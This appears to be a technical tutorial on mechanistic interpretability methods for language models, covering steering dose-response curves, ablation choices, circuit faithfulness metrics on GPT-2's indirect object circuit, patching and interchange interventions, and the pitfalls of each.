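Prompting is a practical baseline for steering, since anyone can ask a model to behave differently. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), prompting was better than steering overall. Steering could match or beat it when the instruction was very general, but fell behind as the instructions became more specific. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that a new steering method beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models tested. Prompting was still better on AxBench, a benchmark that covers many concepts.

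These comparisons show whether steering is worth using, but they provide little evidence about mechanism. A direction that the model uses may steer it less effectively than a prompt because the prompt can change many other activations as well.

### Dose–response curves

Pharmacologists test a drug at several doses and plot the effect against the dose. Researchers can do the same with steering strength. The standard curve is the Hill equation:

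$$E(\alpha) = E_{\max} \frac{\alpha^n}{\alpha^n + \alpha_{50}^n}$$

Here $E$ is the change from the unsteered result, $E_{\max}$ is the plateau, $\alpha_{50}$ is the strength that gives half the maximum effect, and $n$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The threshold is the lowest strength with a reliable effect. Off-target onset is the strength at which unrelated behaviours begin to degrade. A wider gap between these two strengths gives a researcher more room to change one behaviour without damaging others.

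The table shows invented results for a direction meant to improve subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "the keys". Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so an increase indicates damage. The last column is the unsteered accuracy plus a Hill curve with $E_{\max} = 9.8$, $\alpha_{50} = 1.33$ and $n = 2.4$.

| Strength | Agreement accuracy | Perplexity | Accuracy on the Hill curve |
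|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.1% | 18.4 | 62.1% |
| 0.5 | 63.0% | 18.5 | 63.0% |
| 1 | 65.4% | 18.7 | 65.4% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 19.1 | 69.2% |
| 5 | 71.8% | 21.3 | 71.5% |
| 10 | 71.9% | 26.7 | 71.8% |
| 20 | 68.1% | 41.2 | 71.9% |

The threshold is a strength of about 1. Accuracy levels off by a strength of about 5, where perplexity is 16% above its starting value. A researcher who tested only a strength of 20 would report a gain of six percentage points and might not notice that perplexity had more than doubled.

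The Hill curve fits well up to 10 but can't reproduce the fall at 20, because it never decreases. The effect of real steering often peaks and falls in this way. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that as steering strength increased, the target trait grew stronger, peaked and then declined, while coherence fell steadily. Steering can also reduce factual accuracy. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), the least coherent answers from steered models were accurate 30% to 35% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for the most coherent.

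A fitted curve that can only rise or level off can be badly misleading when the measured effect falls at high steering strengths. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared steering in ordinary chat with steering in agents, which use tools over several steps. In one agent test, the effect rose almost to its maximum at a strength of 30 and vanished at 43, after the text had become incoherent. The fitted curve put the strength needed for half the maximum effect at 37, about 20 higher than in chat, but the raw data had crossed the halfway point at a strength about 4 lower than in chat. Pinto excluded the result.

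He also showed why one strength isn't enough to compare two settings. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect in the agent setting was 7% of the effect in chat at one strength and 111% at another. The full curves differed only modestly, with the strength needed for half the maximum effect rising from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent setting. In Gemma-3-12B the shift went the other way, and the agent setting needed only 62% of the strength that chat did. A measurement at a single strength can't separate what pharmacologists call potency, which is how large a dose a drug needs, from efficacy, which is how much it can do at any dose.

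### Selectivity ratios

One way to summarise side effects is to divide the change in the target behaviour by the change in an unrelated one. At a strength of 2 in the table, this selectivity index is

$$\frac{69.2 - 62.1}{19.1 - 18.4} = \frac{7.1}{0.7} \approx 10$$

The index divides percentage points by units of perplexity, so its value depends on how the researcher writes accuracy. If accuracy were a fraction, 0.692 instead of 69.2%, the index would be about 0.1 instead of about 10. An index of 10 therefore doesn't show that this direction is borderline selective, even though some pharmacologists treat 10 as the minimum for a selective drug and 100 as acceptable.

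Dividing each change by its starting value removes the units. Accuracy rises by 11.4% of its starting value and perplexity by 3.8%, so the ratio is about 3. But the ratio still depends on where the accuracy scale starts. If each question has two possible answers, guessing would score 50%, and accuracy *above chance* rises from 12.1 to 19.2 points, or by 59%. The ratio is then about 15, so the same two runs of the model can pass or fail a threshold of 10 depending on whether accuracy is measured from zero or from chance.

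Pharmacologists usually calculate selectivity by comparing two doses in the same unit, such as the dose that half-blocks an unintended protein and the dose that half-blocks the target. The steering equivalent would compare the strength that causes a given amount of damage with the strength that gives half of the benefit. In the table, perplexity is 10% above its starting value at a strength of roughly 3.55, and steering gives half of its benefit at 1.33, so the ratio is about 2.7. If the researcher will tolerate a doubling of perplexity, the ratio is about 13.

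A borrowed threshold is therefore meaningless until researchers have fixed the units, the unwanted effect and the amount of damage they will accept. Even then, nobody has shown that steering vectors with a ratio above 10 are more likely to act through the intended mechanism. Researchers learn more by comparing the ratio with that of random directions, and by choosing a closely related behaviour as the unwanted effect. For example, testing whether a direction for subject–verb agreement leaves other kinds of grammar intact is more demanding than testing whether it leaves arithmetic intact.

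### Steering vectors and tool compounds

Drug researchers use tool compounds, such as the more selective MELK inhibitor HTH-01-091, to test what a protein does rather than to treat patients. A steering vector is similar in that a researcher introduces it from outside, varies the dose and infers something about the system from the response. It may also produce the intended behaviour without acting on the intended representation, just as OTS167 stopped cancer cells from growing whether or not they contained MELK.

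A steering vector is easier to deliver than a drug, which has to enter the cell and survive there long enough to bind to its target. The software adds exactly the chosen vector at the chosen layer.

Steering compares less favourably with drugs on dose. An inhibitor's intended effect plateaus because the drug can't do more than block every molecule of its target. A steering vector has no binding sites to fill, and its effect may plateau only because an answer's probability can't exceed 1. The researcher can keep increasing the vector's strength until the activations no longer resemble any that the model would produce itself. A Hill curve that fits steering data is therefore a convenient description, but the fit isn't evidence of a mechanism like binding.

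A tool compound also has a target that exists independently of it, so researchers could remove MELK from cells and see whether the inhibitors still worked. A steering vector has no equivalent target to remove until someone proposes which later component reads the direction. Researchers could then ablate that component and steer again. If the behaviour still changed, the vector must have another route to the output.

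## Ablation: removing a component

Steering adds something to a network's activations, so it can't show whether the network needed that thing. Ablation tests this more directly. The researcher replaces a component's activation and measures how much of the behaviour remains. The result depends on the replacement value.

### Three replacement values

Let $h(x)$ be the component's activation on input $x$, and let $D$ be a reference set of other inputs. The usual replacements are

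$$\tilde{h}_{\text{zero}} = 0, \qquad \tilde{h}_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x' \in D} h(x'), \qquad \tilde{h}_{\text{resample}} = h(x') \ \text{ for a random } x' \in D$$

Suppose a component outputs $(5, 1)$ when a sentence has a singular subject and $(5, -1)$ when it has a plural one, and $D$ contains equal numbers of both. Zero ablation replaces the output with $(0, 0)$, mean ablation with $(5, 0)$, and resample ablation with either $(5, 1)$ or $(5, -1)$.

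Zero ablation tests whether the network needs anything the component outputs, including the constant 5, which later layers may use as a fixed offset. Mean ablation keeps the 5 and removes only what varies across the reference set, so it tests whether the network needs this component's information about singular and plural. Resample ablation tests what happens when the component carries information from an unrelated sentence. Half of the random draws in this example change nothing, so the researcher has to average over many. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used 15 replacement prompts for each ablation and still found large differences between them.

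All three methods can put the network in a state that no input would produce. The component in the example never outputs $(0, 0)$ or $(5, 0)$. It does output $(5, -1)$, but under resample ablation the other components may still carry information from a singular sentence. Some of the measured damage may therefore come from putting the network in such a state rather than from the missing information.

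Rushing and Nanda measured one such side effect in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges the other components' contributions. For one attention head in Pythia-160M, they examined the 2% of tokens that the head supported most strongly. Ablating the head enlarged the remaining contributions on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

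### The indirect object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model. The researchers wanted to explain how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated prompts from 15 templates and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

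One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, exclude the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 of the network's 144 attention heads carry out this method. They found these heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching (explained in the next section) and sorted them into seven classes.

| Class of heads | Proposed role in the example |
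|---|---|
| Previous token | Mark the token after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate token | Detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier token |
| Induction | Detect the same repetition using the previous token heads' output |
| S-inhibition | Make the name movers attend less to "John" |
| Name mover | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
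| Backup name mover | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

To test the circuit, they mean-ablated every head outside it. They took the means over prompts that used the same templates but three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". One name occurs twice in every original prompt, so averaging over those would have preserved that information. With the other heads ablated, the logit difference was 87% of the full network's, a drop of 0.46. The 26 heads in the circuit did not achieve this alone, because the blocks of neurons also stayed intact and the network could not do the task without them.

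Researchers call this kind of score faithfulness. It measures whether the circuit is sufficient, since the test removes everything outside the circuit. It doesn't show that the circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the negative and backup name movers, and it came within 0.1 of the full network's logit difference, closer than their proposed circuit did.

To test completeness, they removed the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full network $M$. If $F$ is the average logit difference, the gap

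$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every $K$. It was small when they chose $K$ at random or removed a whole class. But when they searched for the worst case by adding heads to $K$ one at a time, the gap reached 3.09, which is almost as large as the original logit difference. The circuit therefore doesn't capture everything the network can do on this task.

The explanation did lead to a correct prediction about new inputs. If the network relies on detecting repeated names, repeating both names should cause more errors. An extra sentence that repeated "Mary" made the network assign a higher probability to the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

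### Why faithfulness scores disagree

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit with small changes to the method. The original work had defined the circuit by the connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When they ablated connections instead, the score rose substantially. At the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, so the isolated circuit typically preferred the correct name more strongly than the full network did. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, ablating at every token position also lowered the scores, and a larger reference set raised them.

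Even the order of averaging affected the score. Suppose the full network has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Dividing the averages gives $2.25/2.5 = 90\%$, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%. The original 87% came from dividing the averages, and averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores. An average near 100% can also hide large errors in both directions. On individual prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

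Miller and colleagues argue that no single ablation method is the correct one, using a tiny transformer that they could check exactly because its weights came from a known program. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it unchanged. Three automatic methods for finding circuits, all based on resampling, had seemed to make mistakes on this network, but they scored perfectly when compared with the circuit defined by resample ablation.

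A faithfulness score depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit. For the indirect object task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the explanation should cover why the network outputs a name at all, and mean ablation if it only has to explain which name. The two methods estimate different quantities, so their scores can differ without either being wrong.

More recent work usually reports a separate score for necessity. Let $m$ be the chosen measure of behaviour, with $m_M$ for the full network, $m_\varnothing$ for the network with everything ablated, $m_C$ with only the circuit intact, and $m_{M \setminus C}$ with only the circuit ablated. Then

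$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m_M - m_\varnothing}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{m_M - m_{M \setminus C}}{m_M - m_\varnothing}$$

In the earlier two-node network, where $A$ and $B$ both copy the input, the circuit {A} has a faithfulness of 1 and a necessity of 0, while {A, B} scores 1 on both. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports both scores in this form. It calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the behaviour, and does not cap values above 100%, so that readers can see the overshoot. The software package *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports results for several ablation methods and marks a score as invalid if the denominator is close to zero.

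These conventions make scores easier to interpret but don't make them consistent. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) derived circuits automatically from four variants of the indirect object task. All four circuits scored higher when the repeated name came first ("When John and Mary went…") than when it came second, as Miller and colleagues had found for the original circuit. The circuit derived from prompts with the repeated name second scored −0.12 on those prompts.

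When circuits of different sizes are compared, the way faithfulness is summarised across sizes can change which method looks better. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared two rankings of components for a grammar task. The first recovered much of the behaviour with very small circuits. The second recovered nothing until the circuit included about 1% of the components, and then overshot full recovery. The second ranking scored higher on two standard summaries, by 1.01 to 0.94 and by 0.95 to 0.94. The first scored higher, by 0.76 to 0.59, on a summary that gives more weight to small circuits.

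### When a small effect misleads

Wang and colleagues expected the network to fail when they removed all the name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, listed in the table as backup name movers, had started copying the name. An experimenter who knew only the 5% figure might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

They suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues then found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 prompts about facts. After they removed a layer of attention heads, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some later blocks of neurons, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes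 restored about 70% of the lost logit.

To measure compensation for a single head, Rushing and Nanda compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, the part of that logit that comes straight from the head's output:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 directly to a logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Self-repair has been found in many later heads across several models on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution.

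Layer normalisation can cause some self-repair without any backup component. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, and removing a head that contributes 0.5 causes layer normalisation to enlarge everything else by 2%. The logit becomes $9.5 \times 1.02 = 9.69$, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the formula gives a self-repair of 0.19 even though no other component changed its behaviour. Rushing and Nanda estimate that layer normalisation offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They also note that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial compensation will rarely hide the most important ones. It's more likely to affect decisions about borderline components.

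One remedy is to remove components in groups. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, studied a 51-million-parameter model trained to recall a codeword from earlier in a text. Removing each of four heads separately lowered its accuracy by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 percentage points, which add up to 36.6. Removing all four together lowered it by 69.2 points, from 84.3% to 15.1%.

Another remedy is to hold later components at their original values so that they can't compensate. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated each class of heads in the indirect object circuit by itself, the backup name movers had a larger effect than the name movers (0.74 against 0.14). When they averaged over many ways of holding later components fixed, the name movers had the larger effect (1.16 against 0.60). But holding all later candidate heads fixed while searching for circuits produced worse circuits in GPT-2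 small and Llama-3.1-8B, so this isn't a general solution.

### When a large effect misleads

A large effect can also exaggerate a component's role. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which suddenly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupted zebra finches' singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region recovered after a while. They attribute the difference to the sudden loss of input, which disrupts other regions as well as removing the silenced region's own function.

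Ablating a component of a network is like the sudden silencing, because the later layers have no chance to adjust. The equivalent of the permanent lesion would be to remove the component, retrain the network and see whether the behaviour returns. If it did, the network could produce the behaviour without the component, but it might still have used the component before the removal and learned a new method during retraining. The same problem arose with the MELK knockout cells, which could have adapted to losing the protein.

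Removing a component may also impair a behaviour only because it impairs everything the model does. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens*, an online guide to evaluating circuits, compares this to cutting a factory's power line, which stops production even though the line doesn't carry out any step of manufacturing. Someone who measured only accuracy could easily miss this kind of general damage in Xu's codeword model. Removing all 16 heads in the first layer reduced accuracy to 12.9%, close to the 15.1% that remained after removing the four selected heads. But it also raised the model's prediction error on ordinary text from 1.71 to 3.96, whereas removing the four selected heads raised it only to 1.82.

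The standard test in neuropsychology is a double dissociation, in which damage to region A impairs task X but not task Y, and damage to region B impairs Y but not X. The second result matters because Y might be easier than X, and so less sensitive to any damage. A researcher could apply this test to the indirect object circuit and a circuit for judging which of two numbers is larger, ablating each in turn and measuring performance on both tasks.

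Vaidyanathan and colleagues turned this idea into a score by subtracting the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. If ablating a circuit removes 90% of the target behaviour and an average of 60% of the others, the score is 0.3. In Qwen3-1.7B, they tested heads chosen by EAP-IG, a fast approximate method. On four of five tasks, removing these heads damaged the target behaviour about as much as removing the heads chosen by the best methods. But the score was negative on three of the five tasks, meaning that removing the heads damaged other tasks more, on average, than the target. EAP-IG had often chosen the same heads for different tasks.

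### Random controls need many seeds

Removing any group of heads may damage a network, so researchers compare the effect of removing the chosen heads with that of removing random ones. Xu matched the random heads to the chosen ones by number and layer, since layers differ in how much they affect the output. In the test, a pair of tokens, A B, appeared in a random sequence, and the model had to predict B when A occurred again. Zero-ablating 11 heads that seemed to specialise in this pattern reduced Pythia 1B's accuracy from 4.05% to 0%.

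The first random control for these 11 heads *raised* accuracy to 36.05%. Xu then drew eight more random sets, for which accuracy averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. Further experiments didn't explain the increases. A researcher who had drawn only the 36.05% set would have greatly overestimated how special the chosen heads were, while one who had drawn only the 0.65% set might have concluded that almost any 11 heads in those layers were necessary. In OLMo 1B, by contrast, the eight extra sets all gave between 0.75% and 1.95%, close to the baseline of 1.00%.

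Xu recommends at least five seeds when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one seed adequate when the effect is small. But a small effect from one seed doesn't show how much the effect varies across seeds. The only control for a smaller set of three heads in Pythia 1B had an effect of 4.40%, and it is unknown whether eight more controls would have had similarly small effects.

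The number of controls also limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. If $b$ of $K$ random sets have an effect at least as large as the chosen set, the probability of such a result by chance is about

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{K + 1}$$

The chosen heads in Pythia 1B had a larger effect than all nine random sets, which gives $p = 1/10$. Reaching the conventional 5% threshold takes at least 19 random sets. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used 100 random sets for each of 75 circuits, and every circuit did better than all of its random sets. Those sets matched the circuits only in their number of connections. This test is easier to pass than Xu's because most connections in a large network probably have little effect on any one task.

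### The minimum report for a claim of necessity

Mechanistic Validity asks for the ablation type and reference set, a random baseline of equal size, and at least two measures of behaviour. The experiments above suggest a somewhat longer list:

- the replacement value, the reference set, the token positions, and whether the researcher ablated whole components or connections
- the behaviour before and after ablation on at least two measures, with the spread across prompts that played no part in finding the component
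- the effect of removing the component alone and together with likely backups
- the effect on ordinary text and on at least one closely related task
- the results of at least 19 random sets, matched by size and layer, with their full range

A researcher with these results can say that the network needs the component for this behaviour, on prompts like these, when the stated value replaces its activation. A small effect from a single ablation is not enough to show that a component is *irrelevant*. The effect should also stay small when the researcher removes other components that could take over along with it, or prevents later components from responding to the ablation.

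## Patching: swapping activations between inputs

Patching is like resample ablation, except that the researcher chooses the prompt that supplies the replacement value. Because the researcher knows how the prompts differ, patching can help show what information a component carries, as well as whether the network needs it.

### Both directions on one pair of prompts

Consider again the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", whose correct next word is "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt, which should be completed with "John". The researcher runs both prompts, reruns one of them with a single activation copied from the other, and measures the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

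Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests sufficiency, and the result is the share of the logit difference restored, as in Asiaee's formula. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests necessity. With $g$ again for the logit difference, the result is the share lost:

$$\text{lost} = \frac{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{patch}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corr}}}$$

Suppose the difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, and two attention heads, A and B, both carry the relevant information. The table gives invented results for patching A alone.

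| How the output depends on A and B | Clean A in the corrupted run | Corrupted A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either clean head is enough for "Mary" | 3 (100% restored) | 3 (0% lost) |
| "Mary" needs both clean heads | −3 (0% restored) | −3 (100% lost) |
| Each head contributes half | 0 (50% restored) | 0 (50% lost) |

A researcher who ran only the sufficiency test would credit A with the whole behaviour in the first case and none of it in the second. A researcher who ran only the necessity test would conclude the opposite. Running both tests distinguishes the three cases. A large restoration in the sufficiency test with little loss in the necessity test suggests that the network has a backup for A.

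Neither test detects a component that does the same thing on both prompts, such as a head that makes the network output a name instead of some other word. Zero ablation could reveal that head.

Patching an entire layer is a useful check on the code. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that copying every position of one layer between prompts of equal length reproduces the other prompt's output exactly, because the later layers receive nothing else that differs. Copying only part of a layer carries no such guarantee. On a sentiment task in Pythia-410m, they copied only the states at the adjective and the verb. At two layers, this restored 120% and 122% of the difference between the two prompts' outputs, so the partial copy changed the output more than switching prompts entirely would.

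### Path patching

A patched head can influence the output directly or through any later component that reads its output. Path patching limits the swap to one route. To test the route from a sender head to a receiver head, the researcher changes the sender's contribution to the residual stream, but only for the receiver:

$$r' = r - s_{\text{clean}} + s_{\text{corr}}$$

Here $r$ is the receiver's input in the clean run, and $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{corr}}$ are the sender's outputs on the two prompts. Every other component still gets the sender's clean output. The receiver computes its output from $r'$, and the layers after it recompute theirs. If the answer changes, the receiver's direct use of the sender's output contributes to the behaviour.

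Researchers mapped the indirect object circuit by starting with the heads that affect the logits directly and repeating this step backwards from there. A null result doesn't rule out all influence of the sender on the receiver, because the sender's information could still reach the receiver through a third component, which this swap leaves untouched.

### Interchange interventions

Even a large patching effect does not show what the component computes. An interchange intervention tests a specific proposal about that. The researcher writes an algorithm with an intermediate variable and matches that variable to part of the network. The researcher then runs both on one input, but replaces the variable's value and the matching activations with those from a second input. If the proposal is right, the network's output should match the algorithm's.

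For the indirect object task, the algorithm might record whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening sentence, then output the name in the other position. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses pairs such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". Both prompts should end in "Mary", but if the algorithm processes the "John and Mary" prompt with the position variable from the other one, it outputs "John". A successful swap therefore makes the network give an answer that is wrong for both prompts. If the swapped activation carried only the answer "Mary", the output would not change, so the test distinguishes information about position from information about the answer.

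Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\, y_i^{\text{network}} = y_i^{\text{algorithm}} \,\right]$$

The bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This score is based on causal abstraction, a theory in which an algorithm describes a network if corresponding interventions on the two have corresponding effects. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes causal abstraction as an account of what it means for a system to implement a computation.

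In one example, a network sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation, "same" or "different". The proposed algorithm has a variable for each pair's relation and compares the two. Researchers could not match these variables to separate groups of neurons, but they could match them to separate sets of coordinates after rotating the activation space. This rotation is a simple alignment map, an invertible function that describes the activations in new coordinates. Distributed alignment search trains the rotation so that swapping activations in these coordinates makes the network give the algorithm's answers.

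Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, used this method to look for the position variable in GPT-2 small. Swapping one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 gave an accuracy of about 70%. Swapping a direction in any single head's output at that layer gave 0%, and swapping one across the two most important heads gave less than 20%. They conclude that the heads have to act together. But the score counts only swaps that flip the answer, so a head that moved the logits a third of the way would also score 0%. These results therefore fit the third row of the earlier table as well as the second.

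### The dormant pathway

Swapping a learned direction raises a problem that swapping a whole component does not. Makelov and colleagues illustrate it with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The signal travels through $h_3$. The first value, $h_1$, varies with the input but does not affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second, $h_2$, could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

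Suppose we now patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected and dormant values. The activation $(1, 0, 1)$ becomes $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Copying $h_3$ would have given the same output, but patching along $v$ doesn't change $h_3$. Instead, the difference in $h_1$ between the two inputs activates a pathway through $h_2$ that the network never uses.

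They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, in the block of neurons at layer 8. This block lies between the heads that output the repeated name's position and most of the heads that use it, but earlier work had found no significant role for the block. Its 3,072 neurons write only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation are disconnected. The researchers trained one direction in the block's activations and one in the residual stream, then swapped the activations along each direction between prompts with the names in opposite orders.

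| Swapped at the last token | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation of the neuron block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Part of that direction that affects the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching along the learned direction in the block removed almost half of the logit difference, although swapping the whole activation slightly increased it. Dropping the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of the effect, as one would expect if that part was driving a dormant pathway.

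Wu and colleagues object to calling this an illusion. They argue that a faithful representation may well have a disconnected part, because the activations that inputs produce need not avoid the dimensions that later weights ignore. To show that the check can reject a good direction, they applied it to $h_3$ in the copying network. The part of $h_3$ that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along this part from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

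This counterexample depends on the vector's length. The patching formula assumes a direction of length 1, while $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ has a length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it would strengthen their case, but patching along the rescaled direction gives exactly 5, so $h_3$ passes the check. The illusory direction also passes, because the output depends only on $2h_2 + h_3$, and every direction that affects the output has the same effective part. The check therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the block writes 768 numbers instead of one.

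They also argue that a direction that flips only 4% of answers doesn't count as a finding. They point out that a large percentage reduction in the logit difference can be trivial, as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components often share a signal, so three components that each removed half of the difference would reliably flip the answer. Both groups can agree that GPT-2 small does not store the position variable in this block. A researcher would probably have reached that conclusion from the share of flipped answers, but might not have from the 46.7% alone.

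### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz compare a learned direction with a swap of the whole activation at the same place, which involves no training. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two prompts' activations, and let $w$ be the gradient of the logit difference, which measures how strongly it responds to each coordinate. For small changes, the effects of swapping everything and of swapping only a direction $d$ of length 1 are approximately

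$$e_{\text{whole}} = w \cdot \Delta, \qquad e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

The separate effects of a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, so the effect of one direction can exceed this total only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

For example, let $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. The whole swap has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of about 1.21, and the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21. The halfway direction has a larger effect than $\Delta$, even though $\Delta$ is the whole difference between the prompts. If $w$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, the whole swap has no effect but the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, as in the dormant pathway.

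Distributed alignment search usually rewards larger effects, so it tends to select directions like the halfway one. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on film reviews, a direction learned at the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective, from maximizing the effect to matching the whole swap's effect. Across fourteen models, the learned effects were close to this target, so most of the excess had come from the original objective.

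Published scores show the same pattern. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, distributed alignment search has a median score two to three times that of swapping the whole state. The sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues trained scored 109.8% at its best layer. Swapping the whole state at that layer scores exactly 100%.

A score above the whole-state result is thus neither extra evidence that a direction isolates a concept nor proof that it doesn't. In the GPT-2 experiment, patching the direction in the residual stream scored 17 percentage points higher than patching the whole state. Both prompts should end in "Mary", so the rest of the residual stream may contain evidence for that answer and pull the output back toward it. If so, leaving the rest out of the patch would be a real gain in precision.

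### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers also use patching to find where a network retrieves facts. They can copy a component's activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the network then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component appears to matter for recalling the location. The natural next step is to edit that component's weights to change the fact.

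However, where patching locates a fact is a poor guide to where an edit will work. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues that found edits could succeed even in weights that did not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues explain this by showing that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to a small edit of the weights.

The equivalence is easy to see for a single prompt. Suppose a block of neurons has activation $h$ and output $Wh$. Patching along $v$ changes the projection by some amount $c$, which adds $c\,Wv$ to the output. The following edit adds the same vector permanently:

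$$W' = W + c\,\frac{(Wv)\,h^{\top}}{\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

since $h^{\top}h / \lVert h \rVert^2 = 1$. The edit needs only an activation that distinguishes this prompt from others and a direction whose effect reaches the logits. A layer can offer both without storing the fact. A successful edit therefore shows what the layer *can* do after a change, while localisation concerns what it does already.

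This explanation also fits a known weakness of such edits. Makelov and colleagues cite other studies in which changing one fact often failed to change facts that follow from it. An edit that adds a new route to one answer would not be expected to update the others.

### Alignment maps that fit anything

Rotations may be too restrictive if a network represents a variable along a curve. But allowing any invertible map is worse, because any algorithm for a task can then be matched to any network that solves it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves this.

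The proof assumes that the inputs are countable and that distinct inputs always produce distinct activations, so an activation identifies its input. It also assumes that each layer has activations leading to every possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order. Under these conditions, a sufficiently complicated map can carry out the algorithm itself, whatever the network does. It can look up the input, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and supply an activation that makes the network produce that output.

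The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. The researchers trained flexible maps on Pythia models of four sizes, using an algorithm for the indirect object task. With randomly initialised weights, all four reached 100% interchange accuracy. After normal training, only the two larger models could do the task.

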